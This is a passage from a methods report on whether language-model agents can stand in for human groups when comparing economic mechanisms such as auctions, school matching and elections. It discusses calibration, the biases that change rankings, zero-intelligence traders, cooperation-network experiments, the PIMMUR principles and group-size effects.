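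### Calibrating groups

Chen and colleagues assume in their formulas that cases are independent, and leave clustered data, such as people within groups, to future work. Members of a group influence one another, so a designer should enter one result per group. If four members copied each other's contributions, the group would provide only one piece of information. Treating 50 such groups as 200 separate people would make the estimate look twice as precise as it is.

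Human data is expensive when groups are large. A market with 20 traders counts as one case, so 50 cases would take 1,000 people. If an experimenter reshuffles people into new groups between rounds, the groups influence one another, so the whole session may count as one case.

The designer also needs data from human groups under each mechanism, because a model's error under one rule may not carry over to another. In the Lost at Sea election with names visible, Claude's agents elected men 8 percentage points less often than people did. With names hidden, Claude's agents elected men 73 percent of the time. Adding 8 points to correct for the earlier error gives a prediction of 81 percent for people, but the human figure was 55 percent, so the correction made the prediction worse.

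A calibrated comparison therefore uses a separate correction for each rule. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops methods for this kind of experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions and use a model's predictions only to make the comparison more precise. Their software, *mixedsubjects*, offers seven ways to estimate the difference between conditions and helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

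At present, the reduction in the number of people needed would be modest. With a 13 percent gain in precision, detecting a ten-point fall in the share of men elected would take about 2,550 people instead of nearly 2,900.

A designer might need fewer human groups if each group played under both rules, since this removes the differences between groups from the comparison. The model would then need to predict how much each group's results change between the rules, which it may do better or worse than it predicts the results themselves. But playing under the first rule may change how a group behaves under the second, so half the groups should start with each rule.

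Hullman and colleagues question whether calibration is practical, because measuring a model's error reliably takes a fair amount of human data, and researchers who have that data may not need the model. Calibration makes most sense when each human group is expensive and a small gain in precision is valuable.

### What the requirement gives up

Defenders of simulation reply that requiring human groups for every rule removes simulation's main advantage, which is searching through many designs cheaply. Testing 100 voting rules on 50 groups of four would take 20,000 people, and calibration at current rates would reduce that only to about 17,700. An article from Stanford University (2025) lists running pilot studies, testing assumptions and estimating sample sizes among the inexpensive uses of simulated participants. These uses don't require the simulation to replace the final human study.

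Hullman and colleagues can accept most of this, but they would add that the search is worth doing only if it picks good designs more often than bad ones. At the worst rates from the 156 experiments, it would pick bad designs at least as often as good ones.

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique "correct but incomplete" because it doesn't distinguish models that replace participants from models that make it easier to study a wide range of people. A simulation used to find confusing instructions before a study in five countries would be the second kind. A simulated search could still miss designs that are hard to put in a prompt, but a designer could reduce that risk by asking people who have run similar elections or auctions to add designs.

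People can also learn about rules from simulations that don't predict what people will do. Wu and colleagues point to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which showed, without reproducing any real city, that segregated neighbourhoods can arise from a few simple rules of behaviour. His model was easy to learn from because anyone could see the rules its agents followed, whereas it is much harder to establish why a language model makes a choice.

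A designer can sometimes avoid that difficulty by checking the result directly. If a simulated bidder finds a way to profit from a false bid in an auction that was supposed to be strategy-proof, anyone can verify it by comparing the gains from the true and false bids. The loophole exists even if no human bidder has found it, though only human groups can show how many people would use it.

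## Which biases change the choice between mechanisms

No simulation could reproduce every human bias, so a designer has to know which ones matter for the choice at hand. The studies discussed so far don't give a general rule, so this report synthesizes a criterion from their results. A simulated group must keep a bias if varying it over its plausible human range can change which mechanism scores best on the designer's objective. Otherwise, the designer can leave it out.

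The range also has to include the level of bias in the simulated group, which may be zero. Suppose between 10 and 30 percent of voters are prejudiced, and hiding candidates' names is the best rule throughout that range, but not when nobody is prejudiced. Simulating 15 or 25 percent would lead to the right rule, but simulating none would lead to the wrong one. If the best rule changed at 20 percent, the simulation would also need roughly the right amount of prejudice.

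### Mistaken beliefs in school choice

School assignment in New Haven, Connecticut, is a real case in which the choice between two mechanisms depends on a bias. The city uses a version of the Boston mechanism, which assigns children to schools from ranked lists. Each school first considers the children who ranked it first, and turns to those who ranked it lower only if places remain. A family that ranks a popular school first and loses the lottery may find its second choice full.

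The main alternative is deferred acceptance. Schools hold places provisionally until they have considered every application, and a child rejected by one school competes for the next on equal terms with those who ranked it first. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof, so families can rank schools in their true order of preference.

An invented example shows why either mechanism could be better. Three schools, A, B and C, have one place each, and three families all prefer A to B and B to C. Families 1 and 2 value the places at 8, 2 and 0 points, while family 3 values them at 6, 4 and 0. A lottery breaks ties.

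| Mechanism | What families do | Who gets what | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | All rank A first | Each has an equal chance of each place | 10 on average |
| Boston, accurate beliefs | Family 3 ranks B first, the others A | Family 3 gets B, and one of the others gets A | 12 |
| Boston, mistaken beliefs | Families 1 and 2 give up on A and rank B first, while family 3 ranks A first | Family 3 gets A, and one of the others gets B | 8 |

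The Boston mechanism lets a family that cares less about getting into school A rank another school first, leaving the place at A to families that care more. This depends on families judging their chances of admission well. If they misjudge their chances, the place can go to the family that values it least.

*Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) surveyed 417 New Haven households. The households misjudged their admission chances by 37 percentage points on average, and they tended to underestimate how much ranking a school lower would reduce their chance of getting in. Many were ranking schools strategically on the basis of wrong beliefs, since 32 percent put a school other than their favourite first.

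The researchers then estimated how much families valued each school, measured in miles of travel, and simulated a switch to deferred acceptance. With families' actual beliefs, the switch benefited the average family as much as shortening each trip by 3.9 miles, or 27 percent of what families gained from being able to choose a school. When they instead estimated the model assuming that families' beliefs were accurate, the switch appeared to make the average family worse off, by the equivalent of adding 1.8 miles to each trip.

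Part of that reversal comes from misreading what families want. If a family skips its favourite school by mistake, an analyst who assumes accurate beliefs will conclude that the family doesn't much like the school. Kapor and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, which kept families' preferences fixed and corrected only their beliefs. The ranking still reversed, but the Boston mechanism beat deferred acceptance by only 0.55 miles, so the two are nearly equal when beliefs are accurate.

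These figures come from a model of families' choices, since New Haven did not run both mechanisms. The model assumes that families would report truthfully under deferred acceptance, but the gain held under a wide range of departures from that assumption. If simulated families had known their chances of admission, the Boston mechanism would have looked better, so a designer would need to give them human misjudgements to get the right answer.

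Families' beliefs about their admission chances still matter after a city adopts a strategy-proof mechanism. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, by Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, finds that these beliefs affect how families search for schools to list, and that live feedback on their chances helps them search more effectively. That feedback would look useless in a simulation where families already knew their chances.

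### Varying one bias at a time

To apply the criterion, a designer would choose a measure of success and use human experiments to estimate how strong a bias tends to be. The designer would then run every mechanism with the bias at zero and at several strengths across the human range, holding everything else fixed, and check whether the same mechanism always comes first. A bias can change the choice by lowering a single mechanism's score by 2 points, but not by lowering every mechanism's score by 10.

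Testing biases one at a time can miss their combined effect. If mechanism A leads by 5 points and each of two biases would cut its lead by 3, neither alone changes the ranking, but together they do. A designer should also run the mechanisms with all the plausible biases present.

When simulated bidders follow a numerical rule, such as bidding 8 percent above value, a researcher can change their bias by changing one number. Language models have no such number, and assigning them personas is an unreliable way to adjust their biases. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) tested this with a classic problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. People respond differently to "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die", although the outcomes are the same, and earlier research suggests that expertise in economics can weaken this framing effect. *CoBRA* compared an agent described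 as a helpful pharmacy shopkeeper, one described as an economics professor, and one with no description. The same description produced significantly different answers across four models. Only GPT-4o mini showed the expected differences between descriptions, and in DeepSeek's model the economist was more susceptible to framing than the shopkeeper.

CoBRA, the tool that Liu and colleagues built in response, measures a bias with multiple-choice questions and scores each answer from 0 for the least biased to 4 for the most. An agent that gives the five answers, from most to least biased, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent averages 2.95. The tool then adjusts the agent and measures again until the score reaches the researcher's target. It can adjust the agent by stating a numbered level of bias in the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it answers, or retraining the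 model. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't let outsiders alter its internal activity, so the numbered prompt is the practical choice for those models.

The bias settings mostly work as intended. Across eight tests of four biases in open models, the rank correlation between the setting and the measured bias averaged from 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the method. Numbered prompts produced the widest range of bias, but in uneven steps. Control was weakest in a card-selection task that measures confirmation bias, where the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.75.

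A score such as 2.6 on CoBRA's dial has no obvious human equivalent, however. People in the original disease experiment saw one of the two descriptions and chose between a safe programme and a risky one, while CoBRA's agents see both descriptions together and say which they prefer. A designer could still test the mechanisms across the dial's whole range and, if the same one always won, reasonably ignore the bias without knowing where people fall on the scale. CoBRA covers only framing, confirmation bias, deference to authority and following the crowd, so overbidding and misjudged admission chances would need new tests. A designer would also have to check that changing one bias didn't alter the agent's other habits.

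### How a biased minority can move the whole group

*Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) argues that individual errors can affect market outcomes because many are systematic, some survive long experience of trading, and nothing drives a confused consumer or worker out of the market. Many economists expect individual mistakes to matter little, because they expect random errors to cancel out, people to learn, and those who keep making mistakes to lose money and leave. The paper argues that the effect of a biased minority depends largely on how it changes everyone else's incentives.

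Two people's actions are strategic complements if an increase in one gives the other person a reason to do more as well. Prices are often complements, since a firm can charge more when its rivals do. Actions are strategic substitutes if an increase in one gives the other person a reason to do less. When some farmers plant more wheat, for example, the price falls and others have reason to plant less. The formal condition for complements in *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) is

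∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ ≥ 0

where uᵢ is one player's payoff, sᵢ is that player's action and sⱼ is another player's. The condition means that a player's gain from doing a little more never falls when someone else does more. For substitutes, the inequality points the other way.

With strategic complements, people who recognise a mistake have reason to go along with it, which increases its effect, whereas with strategic substitutes they have reason to act in the opposite direction. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, helped develop this theory by asking whether sophisticated or naive people influence an economy with complements more.

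Fehr and Tyran ran an experiment to measure how far complements can magnify a small bias. In groups of four, each person played a firm and repeatedly chose a price from 1 to 30. Earnings depended on that price and on the average price of the other three. Halfway through, they cut the money supply by two-thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left real equilibrium earnings unchanged. Everyone received new payoff tables, so nobody had to guess what had changed. Some groups saw their real earnings, while others saw nominal earnings, which players had to divide by the average price to find their real earnings. The best reply to any average price was the same in both versions.

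Groups with real tables soon reached the new equilibrium. Groups with nominal tables took much longer and lost roughly half their income while prices were adjusting. To test how much of this came from people's own confusion, the experimenters had each person play with three computers that always made the best reply. Prices then fell quickly even with nominal tables. Most people weren't especially confused themselves, but they expected human partners to keep prices high, which made it sensible to do the same.

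Testing agents individually could miss this kind of bias, because an agent might always find its own best price and still fail to expect errors from others. The same problem could arise in elections if voters, like some in Lost at Sea, try to guess whom the others will back.

A later experiment compared two versions of the game with identical real payoffs. A player's best price rose with the others' prices in one version (complements) and fell in the other (substitutes). Fehr and Tyran calculated how long prices would take to reach the new equilibrium. If all four players expected the last period's average price to continue, prices would take 12 periods in both versions. If one player instead anticipated the behaviour of the other three, prices would take 11 periods with complements but only 2 with substitutes.

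Human groups did adjust much faster with substitutes. About 70 percent of people moved straight to the new equilibrium price, which the calculation had not predicted. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. With substitutes, the best reply to other people's mistaken prices is far from those prices, so copying them is expensive.

If people make fewer mistakes under one mechanism than under another, a designer can't measure a bias once and apply the same amount to every mechanism. A test that varies one bias at a time then needs a separate range of that bias for each mechanism.

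Camerer and Fehr's *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* extends the argument to preferences. A selfish minority can make a whole group uncooperative if its behaviour gives cooperative people a reason to copy it, and a cooperative minority can make the whole group cooperate if it gives selfish people a reason to do so.

When many members of a group will contribute to a common fund only if others do, a few people who give nothing can bring contributions down across the group. Letting members fine one another might prevent this, but only if some of them will pay to impose a fine. Fines would look unnecessary in a simulation without selfish members and useless in one without members willing to punish, so the designer has to keep both kinds of preference to judge the rule.

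### Calculating the group's error

A short formula combines the size of a bias with the incentive to follow it. Suppose a share s of the group errs by a fixed amount b. Everyone else correctly predicts the group's average error, E, and responds to it with slope k. If k is 0.9, they move 0.9 units in the same direction for each unit of E, and if k is −0.9, they move 0.9 units the other way. The average error is then

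E = sb + (1 − s)kE

and solving for E gives

E = sb ÷ (1 − (1 − s)k)

The table shows the result when biased members err by 10.

| Share of the group that errs | Complements (k = 0.9) | No response (k = 0) | Substitutes (k = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 7.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

If everyone erred, the group's error would be 10. With strong complements, the group's error reaches 71 percent of that when only a fifth of its members err.

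These differences can change which mechanism is better. Suppose a designer loses one point for each unit of group error. Mechanism A creates complements with a slope of 0.9. Mechanism B creates substitutes with a slope of −0.9, but the designer loses another 4 points by running it. With no biased members, A is better by 4 points. If a fifth of the members are biased, the designer loses 7.1 points with A and 5.2 in total with B, so B is better. B becomes better once about 7 percent of the group is biased. If the human share is 20 percent, a designer would wrongly choose A after simulating a group in which none, or only 5 percent, of the agents were biased.

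The formula assumes that unbiased members know how large the group's error will be. In a real market, people have to learn the size of the error from past prices, so the formula describes where a group might settle but not how it gets there.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested whether simulated groups respond to this difference in incentives as people do. They copied an experiment in which six people forecast the price of a good in each of 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. Apart from a little random noise, the average forecast determined the price:

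| Market | Price | Real-world parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) | Speculators who expect a higher price buy more, which raises it |
| Negative feedback | 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) | Farmers who expect a higher price grow more, which lowers it |

Both markets are in equilibrium at a price of 60. Forecasters try to match the price, so k, the change in the best forecast when the average forecast rises by 1, is 20/21 in the positive-feedback market and −20/21 in the negative-feedback market. If one of the six forecasters always forecast 70 and the others predicted the price perfectly, the average forecast would be 8.1 above equilibrium with positive feedback and 0.9 above it with negative feedback.

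Human groups usually reached equilibrium within ten periods with negative feedback, but often kept fluctuating with positive feedback. GPT-4 groups took 10 to 15 periods with negative feedback, and GPT-3.5 groups took about 25. Like people, both models followed price trends with positive feedback but not with negative feedback. However, with positive feedback, GPT-4's prices soon settled slightly above 60, whereas two of the three human markets shown for comparison had large swings. A designer who relied on GPT-4 might conclude that the market hardly needed a rule to stabilise it.

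The results also depended on how much of its own earlier reasoning each agent could see. GPT-4's prices settled in both markets when agents saw their previous three or five messages, but in neither when they saw only the last one, even though agents always saw the full history of prices and their own forecasts. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran these models in spring 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. A designer would still have to check whether such a setting changed the ranking of mechanisms.

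### Rules that let people correct others' mistakes

People who recognise a mistake can offset it only if the mechanism lets them. Fehr and Tyran illustrate this with market experiments on the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to neglect how common something is when judging new evidence. Suppose 15 percent of firms succeed, and an analyst who is right 80 percent of the time predicts that a particular firm will. Out of 100 firms, the analyst would predict success for 12 of the 15 that succeed and 17 of the 85 that fail, so the chance that the prediction is right is 12 in 29, or about 41 percent. When people are given a problem with the same numbers, they most often answer 80 percent.

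Ganguly, Kagel and Moser had people trade an asset that paid 500 francs if a firm succeeded and 50 if it failed. After a prediction of success, the asset was worth about 235 francs on average, but someone who committed the base-rate fallacy would value it at 410. Traders who judged the odds correctly wanted to sell, but each started with only two units and couldn't sell more than they had. Prices stayed much closer to 410 than to 235.

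In other markets in the experiment, 85 percent of firms succeeded. After a prediction of failure, the asset was worth about 314 francs, but someone who committed the fallacy would value it at only 140. Traders who judged the odds correctly now wanted to buy, and each had enough money to buy every unit in the market. Prices came much closer to the correct value, even though most traders still made the mistake.

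Short selling lets traders who think a price is too high borrow units and sell them. Unlike Ganguly and colleagues, Ackert and colleagues tested it, using a market where prices usually rise far above the asset's expected value and then collapse. When each of nine traders could sell up to five borrowed units, price bubbles became smaller and less frequent, and the average price came close to the expected value. If simulated traders never produced a bubble, a designer would see no reason to allow short selling.

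A market also needs enough traders who judge correctly. In an experiment by Kluger and Wyatt on a different probability error, prices were usually about right if at least two of six traders reasoned correctly, but only a quarter of the groups had that many. A simulation with six copies of the typical trader would miss those groups. A designer needs to know how errors vary between people as well as their average size.

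### When the direction of an error matters

Overbidding and underbidding by the same amount can have opposite effects on revenue. In an auction with three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $49, the highest value averages $36.75. In a first-price auction, each bidder's equilibrium bid is two-thirds of their value, so the seller receives $24.50 on average. In a second-price auction, the price is the second-highest value, which also averages $24.50. The error rates in the next table are invented.

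| Auction | Bids compared with equilibrium | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 5% too high | $25.70 |
| Second-price | 8% too high | $26.50 |
| Second-price | 8% too low | $22.50 |

If bidders would overbid by 8 percent in a second-price auction, the seller should choose that format; if they would underbid by 8 percent in it, the seller should choose a first-price auction. Shah and colleagues' error score is 8 percent in both cases. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini tended to err in the opposite direction from people, so a simulation could match the size of the human error exactly and still lead the seller to choose the wrong auction.

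The size of the overbidding in the second-price auction also matters if it could be either above or below 5 percent. At 2 percent overbidding, the first-price auction would earn more, but at 10 percent the second-price auction would.

A government that cared only about efficiency could ignore these errors if every bidder erred by the same percentage, because the bidder with the highest value would still bid most and win in both auctions. Efficiency can suffer when bidders' errors differ. In a second-price auction, suppose one bidder values the object at $40 and bids 4 percent too little, while another values it at $38 and bids 4 percent too much. Their bids are $38.40 and $39.52, so the object goes to the bidder who values it less.

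### When the spread of errors matters

A simulated group can match people's average error and still be wrong about which rule is best, because its members vary less than people do. Suppose four people estimate a cost that turns out to be 100, and four agents do the same:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 120, 130 | 105, 105, 105, 105 |
| Average estimate | 105 | 105 |
| Squared error of the average | 25 | 25 |
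| Expected squared error of one member picked at random | 450 | 25 |

The difference in the last row comes entirely from the spread of the estimates. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates. That variance is 425 for the people and zero for the agents, and it adds to the expected error when a member is picked at random but not when the estimates are averaged.

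With these agents, averaging the four estimates and using one randomly chosen member's estimate would look equally accurate. If collecting four estimates took any time or trouble, a designer relying on the simulation would choose the single estimate. For the people being simulated, that choice would raise the expected squared error from 25 to 450.

Electing a leader to make the estimate would also have different effects among the people and the agents. The best of the four people is off by 10, a squared error of 100, so electing that person would be much better than choosing someone at random, though averaging would be better still. Among the agents, it makes no difference who wins, much as in Claude's Lost at Sea groups.

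A wider spread of estimates also makes the winner's curse worse. If the object in a second-price auction were worth 100 to everyone and all bidders bid their estimates, the winner would pay 120 with the four people as bidders and 105 with the agents. A designer who relied on the agents would underestimate the curse, and might see little reason to give bidders better information before the auction.

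The designer can treat the spread among people like a bias, by varying it over its plausible human range and checking whether the best rule changes. Spread isn't a bias in the usual sense, because people can differ widely without erring in the same direction.

### The main biases by mechanism

The table applies the criterion to five kinds of mechanism. The evidence is strongest for matching, where Kapor and colleagues calculated which mechanism would do better with and without the bias. In the other rows, studies of people support the existence or effect of the bias, but a designer would still have to test whether the bias changes the choice between particular rules.

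| Mechanism | Bias that matters | Objective it affects | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Direction and size of bidding errors under each rule, and how much they differ between bidders | Revenue, and efficiency if errors differ between bidders | Most bids in Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions were above value |
| Matching | Mistaken beliefs about the chance of admission | Families' welfare | Kapor and colleagues found an average error of 37 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two mechanisms |
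| Public goods, such as a common fund | Selfishness, giving only if others give, and willingness to pay for punishment | Total contributions | Camerer and Fehr report that a selfish or a cooperative minority can determine the outcome, depending on incentives |
| Leader elections | Prejudice among voters, and able members' reluctance to stand | The leader's ability and candidates' equal chances | Qian and colleagues' groups mostly elected men when names were visible |
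| Deliberation | How much weight members give to an expert or to the majority | Accuracy of the group's decision | In earlier studies, human teams usually matched their best member once they knew who it was |

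## Whether a human-like group result means human-like behaviour

Group-level results, such as average cooperation or total gains from trade, are the easiest to compare between people and agents, but two groups can reach the same result in very different ways. Economists ran into this problem in the 1990s with programs far simpler than language models.

### Random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random, without learning or strategy. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. The only restriction was that buyers could not pay more than the object was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than their cost. This restriction was enough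 to bring the markets close to 100 percent efficiency.

A small invented market shows how the restriction increases the gain from trade. One seller has an object that cost $2, and two buyers value it at $10 and $5. At each step, a buyer picked at random names a price between zero and their own value, the seller names one between $2 and $10, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The $10 buyer can name higher prices, so that buyer gets the object 78 percent of the time, and the market achieves 86 percent of the possible gain on average. If both buyers named prices between zero and $10 regardless of their values, each would get the object half the time, and the market would achieve 69 percent of the possible gain on average.

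High efficiency is therefore very weak evidence of how traders think. If simulated traders reached 98 percent efficiency, a designer would have no reason to believe they traded like people.

Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the random traders were partly rational, because they refused to trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder called this restriction a budget constraint and treated it as one of the market's rules. But the people running a real market have no reason to stop a buyer from bringing more money than the object is worth to that buyer, and no way of knowing what it is worth. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore part of the traders' own behaviour, and Gode and Sunder's traders did not reach efficient outcomes without it.

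A designer can expect the auction to be efficient with any traders if the rules produce the efficiency, but has to check how the traders behave if the efficiency depends on them refusing to lose money. Most of the people in Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions bid above their value, which risks a loss.

The random traders also failed to reproduce another group-level result, which is that prices in human double auctions soon settle near equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the random traders' prices kept fluctuating. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that estimated from past trades how likely an offer was to succeed and chose its offers accordingly. Price stability therefore distinguishes people from random traders but not from this program, which may not choose offers the way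 people do either.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with hundreds of players

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, looked for the same problem in language models. Their benchmark was an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, a player chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all of that player's neighbours. The player then earned this amount from each one:

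| Player's choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 0 |
| Defect | 10 | 0 |

A player with c cooperating neighbours earns 7c by cooperating and 10c by defecting, so defecting never earns less. But a player with four neighbours earns 28 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects.

One network was a lattice, a regular grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each. The other was uneven, with 604 players who had between 2 and 16 neighbours. People cooperated at similar rates on both, although theory had suggested that uneven networks would encourage cooperation. The experimenters also ran each network with everyone's neighbours reshuffled every round.

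Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced each player with an agent. Before each choice, the agents saw their own and their neighbours' previous choices and earnings. The researchers called the two options "green" and "brown" in the prompts to make the famous game harder to recognise. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

The researchers first tried nine openly available models on the lattice, and these cooperated at very different rates. They picked a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose average came closest to the human one, for the remaining tests. As in the human groups, cooperation among its agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, at similar rates on the two networks. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates:

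| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 37% | 29% | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven | 41% | 31% | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29% | 24% | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32% | 36% | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Because the researchers chose Llama 4 for its fit to the human average, that fit is weak evidence that its agents behave like people. If nine unrelated models each had a 10 percent chance of landing near the human average by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 61 percent. The similar cooperation rates on the two networks are slightly better evidence, since the researchers chose the model using only the lattice. But agents that ignored the network would also cooperate equally on both.

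### The missing spread

On the lattice, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. Chance alone could explain most of the differences between agents. If identical agents each had a 29 percent chance of cooperating in every round, their cooperation rates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.064 after, say, 50 rounds.

The agents also switched between options about as often as chance would predict. People repeated their previous choice 64 percent of the time, but would have done so only 53 percent of the time if they had picked each option at random with the same average frequency. Agents repeated theirs 58 percent of the time, close to the 59 percent expected from random choice at their own average frequencies.

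Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried several ways of making the agents more varied. Neither giving the agents different amounts of randomness in their output nor changing their personas made much difference. Alibaba's Qwen 3, the model with the next-best fit, also varied less than people.

The agents' spread was close to the human spread only on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. When the neighbours changed every round, the agents' spread fell to 0.089, while the human spread rose. This suggests that much of the variation among agents came from their positions in the network, whereas people differed from one another regardless of position.

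A designer needs to know how behaviour varies within a group because many rules act on individuals, not on the average. Average cooperation is the same in a group where everyone cooperates 40 percent of the time and in one where 40 percent of members always cooperate and the rest never do. Suppose a new rule expels anyone who defects in more than 80 percent of rounds, measured over a long period. The rule would expel nobody from the first group, and cooperation would stay at 40 percent. It would remove every defector from the second, and cooperation would rise to 100 percent if the remaining members behaved as before.

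The lattice results allow a rough version of the same calculation if we assume that cooperation rates followed a bell curve. A rule that expelled anyone who defected in more than 90 percent of rounds would remove about 36 of the 625 people but only 2 of the 625 agents, so a designer who relied on the simulation would think the rule hardly mattered.

### Different decision rules, same cooperation

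Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared decision rules by measuring how often a player cooperated given the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. They did this separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. Among people, each relationship was close to a straight line. The agents' choices usually depended on their neighbours too, but often more steeply and less regularly. For lattice agents that had just defected, the line sloped the opposite way from the human one. The agents' cooperation rates on the lattice typically differed from the human rates by about 40 percentage points after a player had cooperated and by 24 points after a player had defected.

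It may seem odd that such different rules could lead to similar average cooperation, but the arithmetic is simple. Leave the neighbours out, and suppose players cooperate with probability a after cooperating and b after defecting. Cooperation then settles at the level p that reproduces itself:

p = pa + (1 − p)b, so p = b ÷ (1 − a + b)

Many pairs of a and b give the same p. The last column of the next table shows what would happen if a designer paid everyone to cooperate in the first round, hoping that the habit would stick:

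| Tendency | a | b | Long-run cooperation | Cooperation in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last choice | 70% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Ignore the last choice | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Switch | 10% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

A designer who had checked only the long-run average couldn't tell which of these would happen.

### Adding random players

Some participants in the human experiment may have played without any stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the agents with programs that chose at random. On the lattice, the correlation between human and simulated cooperation over time then rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the correlation between their round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47. Simulated players repeated their previous choice 63 percent of the time, almost exactly the human rate. But the decision rules still didn't match: the typical error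 after cooperating was 26 points, down from 40, and the line for players who had just defected sloped in the opposite direction from the human one.

The researchers also tried other proportions of random players. Judged only by how closely cooperation on the lattice matched the human level in each round, the best simulation was one in which 60 percent of the players chose at random, ignoring the game. Its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 9.8 for agents alone. Random players cooperate half the time, which probably raised an average that had been too low.

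### The PIMMUR principles

Even when simulated groups produce a familiar social pattern, the prompt may have put it there. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six requirements for simulations that researchers use to draw conclusions about human groups:

| Principle | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Agents differ only in name |
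| Interaction | Agents respond to one another | The researcher tells a lone agent that ten others chose A |
| Memory | Agents carry earlier experience forward | Agents only rephrase the latest message |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't call for the behaviour under study | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | The prompt closely resembles a famous study |
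| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data | Researchers compare results only with a theory |

Of the 34 published simulations that Zhou and colleagues could assess, only three met all six criteria. Zhou and colleagues also showed the studies' instructions to five language models, which correctly guessed a study's purpose 48 percent of the time on average. Such recognition is a particular risk for mechanism design because its standard examples appear in many textbooks. A model that recognises a second-price auction may simply repeat the advice to bid truthfully.

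Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the simulations with the breaches they had identified removed:

| Simulation | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56 to 33 percent |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | "Balanced" groups, in which, for example, all three are friends, fell from 61 to 34 percent |
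| Passing a message down a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the crowd | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents followed the crowd less, and sometimes not at all |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid how many friends each agent had, and let agents talk | The network looked more like data from Twitter |

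In the friends-and-enemies simulation, hiding the experiment's purpose from the agents made the most difference. When agents could recognise the experiment, they often cited the theory it was meant to test as a reason for their choices.

These reruns show that the original results depended heavily on the set-up, but not that the new results are more human-like. The friendship network may be an exception, since it is the only one of the five that Zhou and colleagues compared with human data. People show confirmation bias, so agents that aren't instructed to show it may resemble people less.

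A designer may also have good reasons to break some of the principles. If human experiments have already measured a bias, a designer can reasonably tell agents to show it and study how it affects a mechanism, although the simulation is then no evidence that the bias exists. If an election has published opinion polls, giving agents a count of other voters' intentions only copies what real voters see. Zhou and colleagues accept that the principles aren't a universal checklist and that simpler simulations can be useful for developing ideas.

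### Group size

A simulation that matches human group results at one group size may not match them at another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five encounters, and play usually continues until the whole group uses one word. To simulate very large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

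A single GPT-4o agent had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of 10 did so 72 percent of the time, groups of 100 did so 98 percent of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always did. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

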